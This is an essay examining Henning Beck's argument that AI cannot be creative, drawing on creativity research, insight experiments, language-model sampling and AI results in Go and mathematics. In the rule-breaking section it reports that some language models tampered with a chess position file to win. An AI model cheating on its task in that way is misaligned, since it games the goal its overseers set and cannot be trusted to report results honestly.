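# Henning Beck on whether AI can be creative

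## Henning Beck and the question of machine creativity

Henning Beck, born in 1983, is a German neuroscientist who writes popular books about the brain and gives talks to companies. Since at least 2016 he has argued that computers cannot be creative. He says that creativity means breaking rules and grows out of mental error and sudden insight, while a computer only follows the rules it has. In 2025 he put the argument differently, saying that AI can supply variants of a thing on request but cannot take over the work of questioning the thing itself.

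The dispute over whether machines can be creative is much older than Beck. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". There are now many more cases to judge, because generative AI (systems trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images or other material) produces poems, slogans and designs in bulk.

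### Beck's career and his authority

Beck studied biochemistry in Tübingen from 2003 to 2008 and received his doctorate in neuroscience there in 2012. That year he also won the German championship in science slam, a contest in which researchers have about ten minutes to present their own work to a lay audience, which judges them. He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where his work seems to have been closer to business than to laboratory research. According to a speaker profile, DIGITAL X's *Henning Beck*, he contributed to innovation strategies for technology firms in the Bay Area, and a bookseller's page, Wob's *Books by Henning Beck*, lists a Berkeley diploma in project management.

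He has since appeared regularly in the German media, with a column in the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* and a video series for the web portal web.de. According to another conference profile, nextMedia.Hamburg's *Henning Beck*, he also has a weekly interview slot on the radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova. The agency London Speaker Bureau offers his lectures on where creativity comes from and on whether the brain or AI has "the upper hand".

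In *Biologie des Geistesblitzes* (2013), Beck starts with brain anatomy and nerve cells and works up to the *Geistesblitz*, or flash of inspiration, his word for the moment a new idea arrives. In *Irren ist nützlich* ("To err is useful", 2017), he defends the brain's weaknesses as its strengths. The English edition, *Scatterbrain*, came out in October 2019, according to UNSW Press' *Henning Beck*.

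Beck's research was solid molecular biology, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can have an idea. His doctoral thesis, *Serum response factor and actin treadmilling influence neuronal mitochondrial dynamics* (2012), deals with mitochondria in nerve cells. Mitochondria are the structures that supply a cell with energy. The German neuroscience society, the Neurowissenschaftliche Gesellschaft (2011), published a review in which Beck and Bernd Knöll explained that actin, a protein in the cell's inner scaffolding, also helps control genes. Loose actin molecules hold back a helper protein. When the molecules join into filaments, the helper can enter the cell nucleus and switch genes on.

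None of Beck's profiles from publishers, agencies and conference organisers lists a study by him on creativity or AI. London Speaker Bureau advertises a look "behind the scenes of his research", but that is the agency's wording. Beck himself came closest to announcing such work in *The brain* (2016), an interview with the online magazine of the inspection company TÜV NORD. Asked what he was working on, he said he wanted to know how a two-year-old neighbour could recognise a smoke detector after seeing one once, and how new ideas come to people. He said he had "some good initial ideas" and promised to explain why ideas cannot be digitised. The neighbour and the smoke detector appear again in the introduction to *Irren ist nützlich* (2017).

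Beck speaks as a trained neuroscientist who interprets other people's findings for a general public. He is a specialist in nerve cells, a reader of the research on creativity, and an informed outsider on language models. His claim still deserves consideration, but it has to be judged by his arguments, not his credentials.

### His statements by date

- **2013:** *Biologie des Geistesblitzes* contains a chapter on the flash of inspiration, with a section on what creativity is.
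- **September 2016:** Beck tells TÜV NORD that creativity in computers can be ruled out "by definition", since "creativity means breaking the rules".
- **2017:** Whoever always tries to think "correctly", writes Beck (2017), in *Irren ist nützlich*, sinks to a computer's level: efficient, precise and fast, but also uncreative, boring and predictable.
- **Undated:** In an interview with the reinsurer Munich Re, Munich Re's *The brain works with 20 watts*, he names "the error in thinking" as what separates people from "the uncreative machine".
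- **October 2025:** AI can take on the "easy problem" of creativity but cannot replace the "hard problem", he tells Zinn (2025), in *Good ideas are always a little uncomfortable*.
- **November 2026:** AI makes intelligent action cheap, while questioning and creativity stay scarce; this comes second-hand, from a consultant's summary of a newspaper interview, Januschewsky (2026), in *Henning Beck und KI*.

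### What counts as creative

Röska-Hardy's July 2024 essay *Are Large Language Models More or Less Creative than Humans?* gives a definition of creativity that researchers widely accept. Something is creative if it is new and also valuable or fitting in its context. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A random string of letters is almost certainly both new and worthless (Kant called such things "original nonsense"), while a correct railway timetable is useful but not original.

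The British philosopher Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* (1990) shaped much of the later debate on computers, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolchild who works out an old proof unaided is creative only in the first sense. The distinction is difficult to apply to a system trained on a large share of what people have written, because it is hard to establish what its training data contained.

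The standard definition of creativity does not involve rules. Beck instead uses rule-breaking as his criterion, which means dropping or changing the rules of a task rather than working within them. Some creative work would fail this test, such as a new and good sonnet that keeps every rule of the form, and some worthless work would pass it.

Creativity can also be judged by either the product or the process. Suppose two people hand in the same excellent slogan, but one of them got it by pulling words out of a hat. Anyone who judges only the product has to rate the two equally, while anyone who judges the process will say that only one of them was creative. Röska-Hardy starts from the product but also has to consider the process, because she excludes novelty that comes from chance, ignorance or delusion, and nobody can tell from a slogan whether luck produced it.

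She herself compares how people and language models come up with ideas. According to the research she summarises, a person first recognises a problem and searches memory for material. The default network, a group of brain regions that works below awareness, then helps to generate ideas, and after a period of incubation one of them seems to arrive by itself. The central executive network then checks that idea for originality and fit. A language model computes only when a user enters a prompt, and in her view it cannot tell which of its many ideas are any good. She concludes that models can produce output that people rightly judge creative, but that the models are less creative than people. Her claim about the models' judgment is the weak point, because she bases it on a description of how they are built and reports no test of whether they can sort good ideas from bad ones.

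Others put more weight on the process of creating. Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) reports on a study according to which AI separates artistic output from human growth, and the true value of creativity lies in personal experience. If that is right, a machine's poem lacks what matters however good it is, but then no poem could count as evidence on whether AI can be creative.

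Beck's remarks of 2016 and 2017 are about how brains and computers work, while his later ones are more about results. Januschewsky reports that by November 2026 Beck did not mind whether an idea came from a person, a machine or both, as long as it was "gut gedacht" (well thought).

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also sorted creativity by what happens to the ideas. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity means finding possibilities that nobody had noticed within an existing style or theory, as a composer does when writing a fine new fugue within the rules of counterpoint.

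Transformational creativity is rarer. It changes the rules of a field, making previously impossible ideas possible. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key that had organised European music for centuries, and composers could then write pieces that would earlier have counted as mistakes. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

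Beck's rule-breaking is close to this last kind and leaves out the other two, which makes it a demanding standard for people as well as machines. Boden observed that most professional scientists and artists make a respectable living from exploration. A machine that never changed a rule might still be creative in the way most working composers are. The line between exploration and transformation is also not sharp. Schoenberg's step was plainly a transformation, but a composer who relaxes one rule of counterpoint for one passage could be doing either, depending on how one describes the rules.

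### How a language model produces text

Whether a machine can do any of this depends partly on how it works. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these through many layers of calculation (96 in the older model GPT-3, as Röska-Hardy notes). These layers calculate how the tokens relate to one another, so "bank" is treated differently near "river" than near "loan". The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

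The scores become probabilities by a standard formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called temperature. The model then picks the next word at random, weighted by probability, which is called sampling. It adds the word to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Because of sampling, the same question does not always get the same answer.

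An invented example shows the effect of temperature (T) on three candidate words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 2, the probabilities move closer together, to roughly 51, 31 and 19 percent, and the least likely word appears about twice as often. At T = 0.5, the most likely word has a probability of 87 percent and the least likely less than 2 percent.

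So a model that samples doesn't simply repeat the likeliest phrase or choose words purely at random. Chance enters only at the last step, when the model picks a word using probabilities that come from its training and the text so far. Röska-Hardy's exclusion of lucky novelty therefore fits the words from the hat much better than it fits this weighted choice. Raising the temperature makes the text stranger, but that helps only with the first half of the standard definition. Past a certain point, the words stop fitting together and the result is what Kant called original nonsense.

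### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI cannot be creative can be about the meaning of the word "creative", about existing machines, or about every machine anyone could build. People easily switch between these readings, and Beck does too.

Beck's phrase "by definition," from 2016, fits the first reading. No experiment can test a definition, but one can ask whether it matches what people ordinarily call creative, and whether it would exclude people whom everyone counts as creative, such as the composer of the fugue. A critic who prefers the standard definition is using the word differently and has not lost the argument. Beck also assumes that computers cannot break rules, which is a claim about machines and could be false whatever "creativity" means.

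In the Munich Re interview he is more cautious and speaks of "today's technology", which he thinks can only recognise patterns. A claim about what present machines cannot do has to be tested on particular systems. One clear success would refute it, while a failure counts only against the system that failed. The claim also needs a date, because it can quickly become outdated. When Beck told TÜV NORD that a computer needed tens of thousands of pictures to recognise a cat with 70 percent probability, he was describing the programs of 2016, and his description is not evidence about models from ten years later.

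The strongest reading also appears in the 2016 interview, where he calls being uncreative a price that computers "will always have to pay". Failed tests cannot establish "always", however many there are. That requires an argument that names something creativity needs and shows that no machine could have it, however it was built. Such an argument is hard to make because the brain is also a physical system, so it has to identify a property of the brain that nobody could reproduce. Beck's main candidate is error. He has not entirely ruled out machine creativity, though. He told Munich Re that a machine more intelligent than a human being is "conceivable in theory", although he was talking about intelligence, which he treats as only one part of human thought, alongside creativity.

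## The error-prone brain and the flash of insight

Beck makes his case for error most fully in the introduction to *Irren ist nützlich*. He writes that the brain is a mistake weighing about 1.5 kilos, which miscalculates, forgets and drifts off. To prove it, he asks the reader to start with 1,000 and add 10, 1,000, 50, 1,000, 30, 1,000 and 10. The total is 4,100, though it is tempting to answer 5,000.

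Across the introduction and his interviews, Beck argues that brains work imprecisely and lose concentration easily, so thoughts that have little to do with each other sometimes meet. When two of them fit, the person feels a flash of inspiration, which Beck compares to joining two puzzle pieces. In his account, this doesn't happen in computers because they only calculate correctly. Beck writes, "It is error, imprecision in thinking, that makes us superior to computers."

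Beck's emphasis may have been different in 2013. The publisher's description of *Biologie des Geistesblitzes*, reproduced by the online shop Readzis, presents the brain as a heap of vain, lazy cells that constantly miscalculate and get distracted by their neighbours, and calls it a miracle that the brain works at all and that people are so creative. This suggests that people have ideas despite the miscalculation, whereas in 2017 Beck says they have them because of it. A blurb is weak evidence of an author's views, and the contents list from the bookseller Lehmanns shows only that the chapter on the flash of inspiration runs to about 70 pages and covers the brain at work, then its cells, then some practical lessons.

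In this argument, "error" can mean a wrong total, a wandering thought, a vague concept or a failed invention. An engineer may learn a great deal from a failed prototype, but nothing new comes from answering 5,000. Beck concedes that not every error has something good about it and that the dose matters. This raises the question of which kinds of error research on insight has found useful.

### Half a second before the idea

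Beck told Zinn in 2025 that the brain areas for language, memory, attention and decision-making become active in a flash of inspiration, and that they synchronise just before it. A much-cited pair of experiments partly supports this. Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, gave people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and 30 seconds to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each solution, the participants reported whether it had come as a sudden "Aha!". The comparison is well controlled because the same puzzles could produce both kinds of solution.

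The first group worked in a brain scanner. The 13 people whose data were usable solved 59 percent of the puzzles and reported insight for a little over half of their solutions. In 12 of the 13, a strip of the right temporal lobe near the ear was more active for solutions with insight than for those without. A second group of 19 wore electrodes on the scalp, which measure timing much more precisely. A burst of fast electrical activity appeared over the same area about 0.3 seconds before people pressed a button to signal that they had the answer. Unexpectedly, a slower rhythm also grew stronger over the back of the head on the right, from about 1.4 to 0.4 seconds before the button press. The researchers took this as a sign that the brain was briefly damping visual input, so that a faint association had a chance to reach awareness.

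Beck is therefore right that something measurable happens just before an insight, but his account goes beyond this evidence. Jung-Beeman and colleagues measured how strong the activity was at each place, not whether distant areas synchronized, and several areas responded about equally to solutions with and without insight. The details also vary between studies. *Deconstructing Insight*, a later study with similar puzzles, found the fast burst further back in the head and no sign of the slower rhythm, though its participants rated how sudden the solution felt on a four-point scale. Attempts to produce insights by stimulating the brain have also had mixed results. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper, cites work in which rhythmic stimulation over the right temporal lobe led to more insight solutions, while *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*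 reports no significant effect from a weak steady current.

A bigger difficulty for Beck's argument is that the 2004 experiments compared correct solutions with other correct solutions, so they can't show what mistakes contribute. The researchers proposed that the left half of the brain links a word strongly to a few closely related words, while the right half links it weakly to many distantly related ones. These wider sets of associations overlap more often, so "pine", "crab" and "sauce" can all lead to "apple". This useful vagueness is the nearest thing to Beck's imprecision, and he could fairly cite it, but a vague association isn't a false one. In the same explanation, actual error is an obstacle to insight. People get stuck because the puzzle or their own habits lead them to a wrong approach, and the insight can come once that approach has faded from their minds.

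### Wandering minds

Beck told Munich Re that the brain "goes walkabout" during distractions such as cycling, hiking or cooking, and that this is especially powerful if one has been thinking about a problem beforehand. He connects it with the default network, a group of brain regions that Röska-Hardy also credits with generating ideas.

Baird, Smallwood and colleagues tested something very close to this in *Inspired by Distraction* (2012). They asked 145 students to list unusual uses for two everyday objects, a standard test of divergent thinking, with two minutes for each object. One group then continued without a break. The others first spent 12 minutes sitting quietly, doing an easy task with digits on a screen, or doing a harder version that required them to keep the last digit in mind. Everyone then listed uses for the same two objects and two new ones. The researchers gave points for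 uses that were rare in the whole sample.

Only the group with the easy task improved clearly, and only on the objects it had seen before. This fits Beck's condition that one must have worked on the problem first. It fits less well with his remark that the default network "kicks in when we are doing nothing", because the students who sat quietly gained no more than those who had no break. The link to mind wandering is also weaker than the study's title suggests. Students rated their mind wandering from memory after the break, and on a scale from 1 to 5 the average was 2.47 for the easy task and 2.15 for the harder one.

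Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues ran two studies with 443 people in total and found no evidence that mind wandering during a break improves divergent thinking. They interrupted people during the task to ask what they were thinking about, which is more reliable than a questionnaire afterwards. Their first study is not an ideal test, because participants knew they would have to find uses for a brick but didn't try until after the break, and Baird and colleagues had also found no gain on objects that participants hadn't worked on before the break. However, according to Murray and colleagues, Smeekens and Kane (2016) did repeat a problem after an easy task and found no relation between mind wandering and creativity.

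Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people on unusual uses and three-word puzzles, and separated mind wandering that people noticed from mind wandering they didn't. Neither kind made a difference to unusual uses. On the word puzzles, noticed wandering was associated with better results on easy items people had already seen, and unnoticed wandering with worse results on new items of medium difficulty. If anything, the state most like Beck's scatterbrain hurt performance, though these effects are small, appear only in particular subgroups and may not hold up. The evidence for taking a break with an undemanding task is better. *Propensity or diversity?* reports that a meta-analysis by Sio and Ormerod (2009) supports it, but it is doubtful that mind wandering is the reason such breaks help.

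Laboratory tasks with bricks differ greatly from real creative work, so a diary study is a useful check. *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, 2019) reports on 185 physicists and professional writers who noted their most important creative idea every evening for one or two weeks. About one idea in five came while the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something else. Participants rated these ideas no more creative or important than the rest. But in the first group of participants, 26 percent of ideas that broke a deadlock arrived during mind wandering, compared with 14 percent of ideas on problems that were going steadily.

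Beck told Zinn that hardly anyone has good ideas "sitting hunched over in thought", but in Gable's diaries, physicists and writers had 57 percent of their ideas while actively pursuing the relevant project. A walk still seems worth trying for someone who is stuck.

Beck gives conflicting advice on distraction. In the same interview, he recommends both letting the mind drift and having time "free from distractions and sensory overload". Mangion (2020), in *Finding patterns*, a friendly review of *Scatterbrain* for the British Psychological Society's magazine, noticed the same conflict in the book, which treats both removing distraction and being distracted as beneficial. The two can be reconciled if outside interruptions, such as a ringing phone, differ from drifting thoughts, and the damped visual signal of 2004 is tentative evidence that they do. But then it is misleading to praise distraction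 in general.

### Are flashes of insight mistakes?

Even if insight grows out of error, it seems to be reliable in puzzles with a right answer. Salvi and colleagues (2016) found that solutions people reached by insight were more often correct than those they worked out step by step. According to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, this was true of four kinds of puzzle: three-word problems, anagrams, rebus puzzles and fragmented line drawings.

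*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives figures from a later test with more than 400 people. On three-word problems, 63 percent of the answers that came by insight were correct, compared with 38 percent of the analytic ones. On two other word puzzles, insight answers were correct 38 and 63 percent of the time, compared with 19 and 34 percent for analytic answers.

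Salvi's group suggests that part of the gap may arise because an insight comes complete or not at all, whereas someone working through a problem can run out of time and guess. The feeling of insight doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, cite an older study by Metcalfe, whose participants often felt very close to a solution and then gave a wrong one. The puzzles also have a single answer each, unlike a slogan or a business plan. *The Aha! Glow* points out that in open-ended tasks people may have nothing to check the feeling against. It also cites evidence that people overestimate how much creative work comes from sudden insight and underestimate sustained effort, a bias that a book about the *Geistesblitz* is unlikely to correct.

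These findings suggest that loosened attention helps people have insights, though a mistake could still lead to a good idea. *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* summarises the usual explanation, which is that when attention is less focused, obvious associations weaken and remote ones become easier to reach. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The experiments described here did not test Beck's stronger claim. To do that, researchers would have to lead some people into a mistake, leave others alone and compare how many insights each group has afterwards.

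The psychologist Nick Haslam saw a related weakness in the book as a whole. In *Nick Haslam reviews Scatterbrain*, he calls its conclusions "almost Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything was for the best. Beck shows the strength hidden in a weakness in some chapters but only documents the weakness in others. Haslam also objects that perhaps half of the science in the book is ordinary psychology labelled as neuroscience. Mind wandering is a good example, since Baird and colleagues used questionnaires and a typing task and recorded no brain activity. Haslam otherwise liked the book, and Publishers Weekly's *Scatterbrain* (2019) called it "delightful" without questioning Beck's claim that errors lead to ideas. The publisher's advertising goes further than Beck, and NewSouth's *How the mind’s mistakes make humans creative, innovative and successful* calls brain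 freezes "proof of our superiority to computers and AI".

### Computers that get things wrong

The last step of the argument has aged worst. "Computers make no mistakes, and if they do, they crash," Beck wrote in 2017. That was already an overstatement, since a spreadsheet with a faulty formula can produce wrong totals for years without crashing. A language model can also invent a court ruling without crashing, and that mistake is harder to blame on a programmer than the faulty formula is, because nobody instructed the model to make it.

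Beck prints a row of 27 Ms and invites the reader to count them, to show that the brain is not built to process information like a machine. But language models also used to get such counts wrong regularly, because they receive text as tokens rather than single letters. Error therefore no longer separates people from machines, so either these models are creative or making mistakes is not enough for creativity.

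One experiment suggests that randomness is not enough for creativity. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) had a model write stories from one fixed prompt and changed only the temperature. Higher temperatures correlated weakly with novelty and more strongly with incoherence. The experiment covered one task and a model that is now several generations old, so the result is best read as a finding about earlier models. Still, it is what one would expect from the standard definition of creativity.

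Beck's best reply would be that people learn from their errors. He writes that his two-year-old neighbour walks clumsily and speaks in fragments, but that every mistake spurs the child to do it differently next time and perhaps a little better. Inventors and artists also "learn from their mistakes", he told Munich Re. On this view, the value lies in what people do with an error, whereas turning up a model's temperature only varies its output by making unlikely words more common. This is a good reply, but Beck would have to give up the claim that imprecision alone makes people superior.

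How well the argument works against present systems depends on whether they are being trained or used. During training, a language model literally learns from its mistakes. A procedure repeatedly compares its prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Once the model is in use, those numbers normally stay fixed. It can still run a piece of code, read the error message and try something else, but the lesson is lost when the session ends unless someone stores the result or trains the model further. The neighbour retains what he learns and needs far fewer attempts; after playing with a toy car once, he knows what a car is. Digital X's *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz* still used this contrast to advertise a talk Beck gave in March 2026, promising an explanation of "why a toddler beats every deep learning algorithm". A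 child's advantage in learning from a single example is real and impressive, but a system that learns more slowly can still have ideas.

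## Breaking the rules: Beck's chess example

In September 2016 an interviewer for TÜV NORD asked Beck whether computers can be creative. The first three sentences of his answer form a complete argument:

1. Creativity means breaking the rules.
2. Computers cannot break rules.
3. Therefore computers cannot be creative.

Beck was willing to call computers intelligent, since for him intelligence only means using resources efficiently, and he pointed out that birds are intelligent too. He wasn't surprised that computers win at chess, because they only have to calculate quickly and without mistakes.

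Beck then said that "only we are able to invent a new form of chess" and that he wouldn't worry until a computer took up the online role-playing game World of Warcraft by itself "because it's more fun than chess". In the version he published in *Irren ist nützlich* a year later, the computer has to start making mistakes and then announce that chess is boring and that it is off to play World of Warcraft.

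He gave Munich Re a more practical example. A driver has to follow the rules of the road, but someone building a new car has to "abandon set ways of thinking and even disregard rules".

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "rules" means the same thing in each. Neither condition holds.

### Does creativity require broken rules?

A game of chess can be creative without breaking any rules, like the sonnet that keeps every rule of its form. Tournaments have long awarded brilliancy prizes for especially beautiful games, all played with legal moves. Breaking a rule also isn't enough to make a move creative, since a player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule without creating anything.

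Inventing a new form of chess is different from cheating at it. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, because strong players had memorised so many openings. He replaced one of the game's rules with another, and he had a good reason. Beck probably has this kind of change in mind, and it is close to Boden's transformational creativity. If so, Beck's first premise describes only one kind of creative work, and he can conclude at most that computers can't do that kind.

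### Which rules can a computer break?

The second premise is true of the instructions that a program runs on. A processor carries them out exactly, and even a program that rewrites its own code does so by following instructions. However, a brain follows the laws of physics and chemistry just as strictly, and nobody thinks this makes a composer uncreative, so following rules at this level can't be what separates people from machines.

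The rules of a task are different because they set which moves or answers are allowed, and computers can break them. In 2025 Palisade Research told several language models to win against a strong chess program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by tampering with the file that stored the position. This refutes Beck's premise for the rules of a task, but it doesn't show that machines are creative, because cheating creates nothing.

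The remaining rules are the conventions of a field, meaning what its experts believe, which methods they trust and which ideas they dismiss. Beck's car designer breaks conventions when she puts the engine somewhere new, but she can't ignore friction, and the finished car still has to pass its safety tests. If creativity means breaking rules at all, it means breaking conventions, or changing the rules of a task as Fischer did. Beck's argument therefore only works by switching between meanings of "rule". Computers can't break the rules they run on, but different rules matter for creativity, and finding out whether computers can break those requires looking at cases.

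### Yavalath and move 37

If "a new form of chess" can mean any new board game, a computer had invented one in 2007, nine years before the interview. Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, devised Yavalath. Browne had written a language for describing board games. Ludi combined and altered the rules of existing games, played the results against itself and scored them on qualities such as how long the outcome stays uncertain. In Yavalath, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses, so a player can sometimes force the opponent to block a threat with a move that loses the game. A publisher later released Yavalath.

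Beck could reply that Ludi changed the rules of games only by following Browne's rules for changing them. That is true, but brains also follow rules in that sense. A better objection is that Browne decided what counts as a good game.

In March 2016, half a year before Beck's interview, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a legal move that broke with the accepted view of good Go play. It was the 37th move of the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and no human player would have made it, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox*. The organisers checked that the system was working properly. Professional players mocked the move at first and later called it creative.

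A move can serve a purpose and still be original, so it is a weak objection to say that AlphaGo was only maximising its chance of winning. Lee Sedol was also trying to win. Alexei Efros, a pioneer of computer vision, has a more useful objection, which the Heidelberg Laureate Forum also reports. Go and chess are closed worlds with simple, well-defined rules, so a computer that searches them may find something people have missed. Art isn't closed, and nobody knows what will count as art in a hundred years. Efros said he would be surprised to see anything like move 37 in literature, art or music.

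Max Planck Neuroscience's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in such a closed world, in which 1,155 participants tried to earn as many points as possible. The best strategy was to accept small losses early for much larger gains later. Of 600 people in groups without AI, only one found it independently. A learning algorithm also found it, and in most of the groups that could learn from the algorithm's example, people kept using the strategy and passed it on. The researchers deliberately built the task around people's wish to avoid short-term losses, so the gap is weak evidence about other problems. But it does show that a machine can be free of a habit that holds nearly everyone back.

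### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics falls between Efros's two cases. It is like art in that there is no limit to what one might try, but like a game it has a clear test of success, because a computer can check a proof.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It reached this new result with existing methods. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, this shared belief acted as a convention, and the model got further because it was not bound by it.

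Two results from October 2026 go further. One concerns both 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which takes about n² steps for n numbers by the textbook method. All-pairs shortest paths means finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades researchers had found only slight improvements, and many assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reproduces a text from about two years earlier that calls both assumptions "widely believed". The main reason it gives is that many people had tried and failed, which the author concedes is not mathematical evidence.

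Both assumptions were false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered and that they simplified and strengthened. It lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, even ignoring all other overhead. The result matters because it shows that the barrier could be broken.

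Before Claude found its algorithm, researchers had shown that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would speed up both 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Solving it means computing a few chosen entries in the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers. Fast methods of matrix multiplication seemed useless because they compute every entry, including the unwanted ones. Claude's algorithm uses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but omits the operations needed only for the unwanted entries.

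Claude overturned what most experts believed, using tools they already knew. Combining those tools in this way was not entirely new to the field either, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

The other October result is harder to describe this way. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many results from an internal model, including a proof of computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

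The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), published the text messages she sent him on the night of the release. She complained that the paper was horribly written and that much of it was unclear, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this sense stores information with so much repetition that a few spot checks can reveal an error. Researchers had several standard codes, and Moshkovitz wrote that this one was neither the long code nor the short code but "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

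These are first impressions, but they come from someone who knew the existing methods very well and didn't recognise the central construction. The proof also comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. It is therefore new and valuable, as the standard definition requires, and it departs from the field's methods and expectations. If Beck's car designer is creative because she abandons set ways of thinking, it is hard to see why the proof wouldn't count as creative too.

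### Has a computer ever dropped its task?

Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that the 3SUM algorithm emerged while an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography. One concerned constructions whose security depends on a certain network problem being hard to solve. Claude was supposed to verify and improve the constructions, "but instead developed this algorithm". It found a fast method for average cases and then one for all cases, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

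Claude was like a locksmith who is asked to improve a lock and works out how to open every lock of that type. It did literally leave its task. But anyone who checks such a construction thoroughly has to check the assumption it depends on, and a human cryptographer might well have done the same. The change of direction still served the original purpose, which makes it quite different from giving up chess for something more fun.

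An incident that Anthropic mentioned in October 2024 looks more like what Beck had in mind. While the company was recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped and began looking through photos of Yellowstone National Park. This is weak evidence of boredom, since Claude was operating the computer by clicking on the screen and could have reached the photos through a wrong click.

Even a clear case would not prove much about creativity. A teenager who abandons homework for World of Warcraft shows a will of his own, but he hasn't had an idea, and he has moved to a game whose rules other people wrote. The announcement Beck asks for in the book is even less informative now, because a language model can easily write that chess is boring without meaning it.

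Beck's "because it's more fun" resembles a demand made in 1949 by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Alan Turing replied a year later that by this standard nobody could be certain that other people think either. His reply doesn't show that machines feel anything, but it explains why no behaviour, however human, would settle whether they do.

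### Who chooses the goal?

Beck's view is stronger without his points about rules and boredom. One can accept that machines solve problems in unexpected ways and still hold that they don't choose which problems to solve. The cases so far support this position. Browne wanted new games, DeepMind wanted to win at Go, and the Max Planck researchers decided what earned points. Claude went further than its instructions, but an employee had directed it to cryptography.

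OpenAI chose the goals for its mathematical results, too. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 of them, of which 63 percent are full solutions. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This suggests that people contributed little beyond the question. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts also hinted at an approach.

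The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak (2025) gives the fullest defence of this position in *Human versus artificial creativity*. He argues that human creativity depends on autonomy, meaning an inner motivation to create, the ability to choose one's own goals, materials and methods, and the ability to judge the result. His example is his own poem "The Sifter". He got the idea from a television series in which a dying prince spoke of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had burned down two months earlier, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins. He decided within minutes to write the poem, which took him three and a half months. He then gave the prince's words to GPT-5 and asked for an 18-line poem, which began to appear after about 15 seconds. Two poetry experts who weren't told which poem was the machine's both identified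 it.

Holyoak wrote his poem unprompted, "simply because I felt like it", while GPT-5 wrote only because he told it to. That difference is real, but the comparison can't show that a model is unable to choose a subject, because Holyoak had already chosen the subject. The comparison also includes only one poem by Holyoak, who acknowledges that he designed the comparison himself.

The most serious objection to this view is that people often do creative work toward goals that others have set. Michelangelo painted the Sistine ceiling because a pope commissioned it. Moshkovitz spent years on a conjecture that Khot had proposed, and if she had found the strange new code herself, nobody would have called her uncreative for working on his question. Choosing a problem and solving it are separate creative achievements, so a machine that can't choose its own problems may still solve them creatively.

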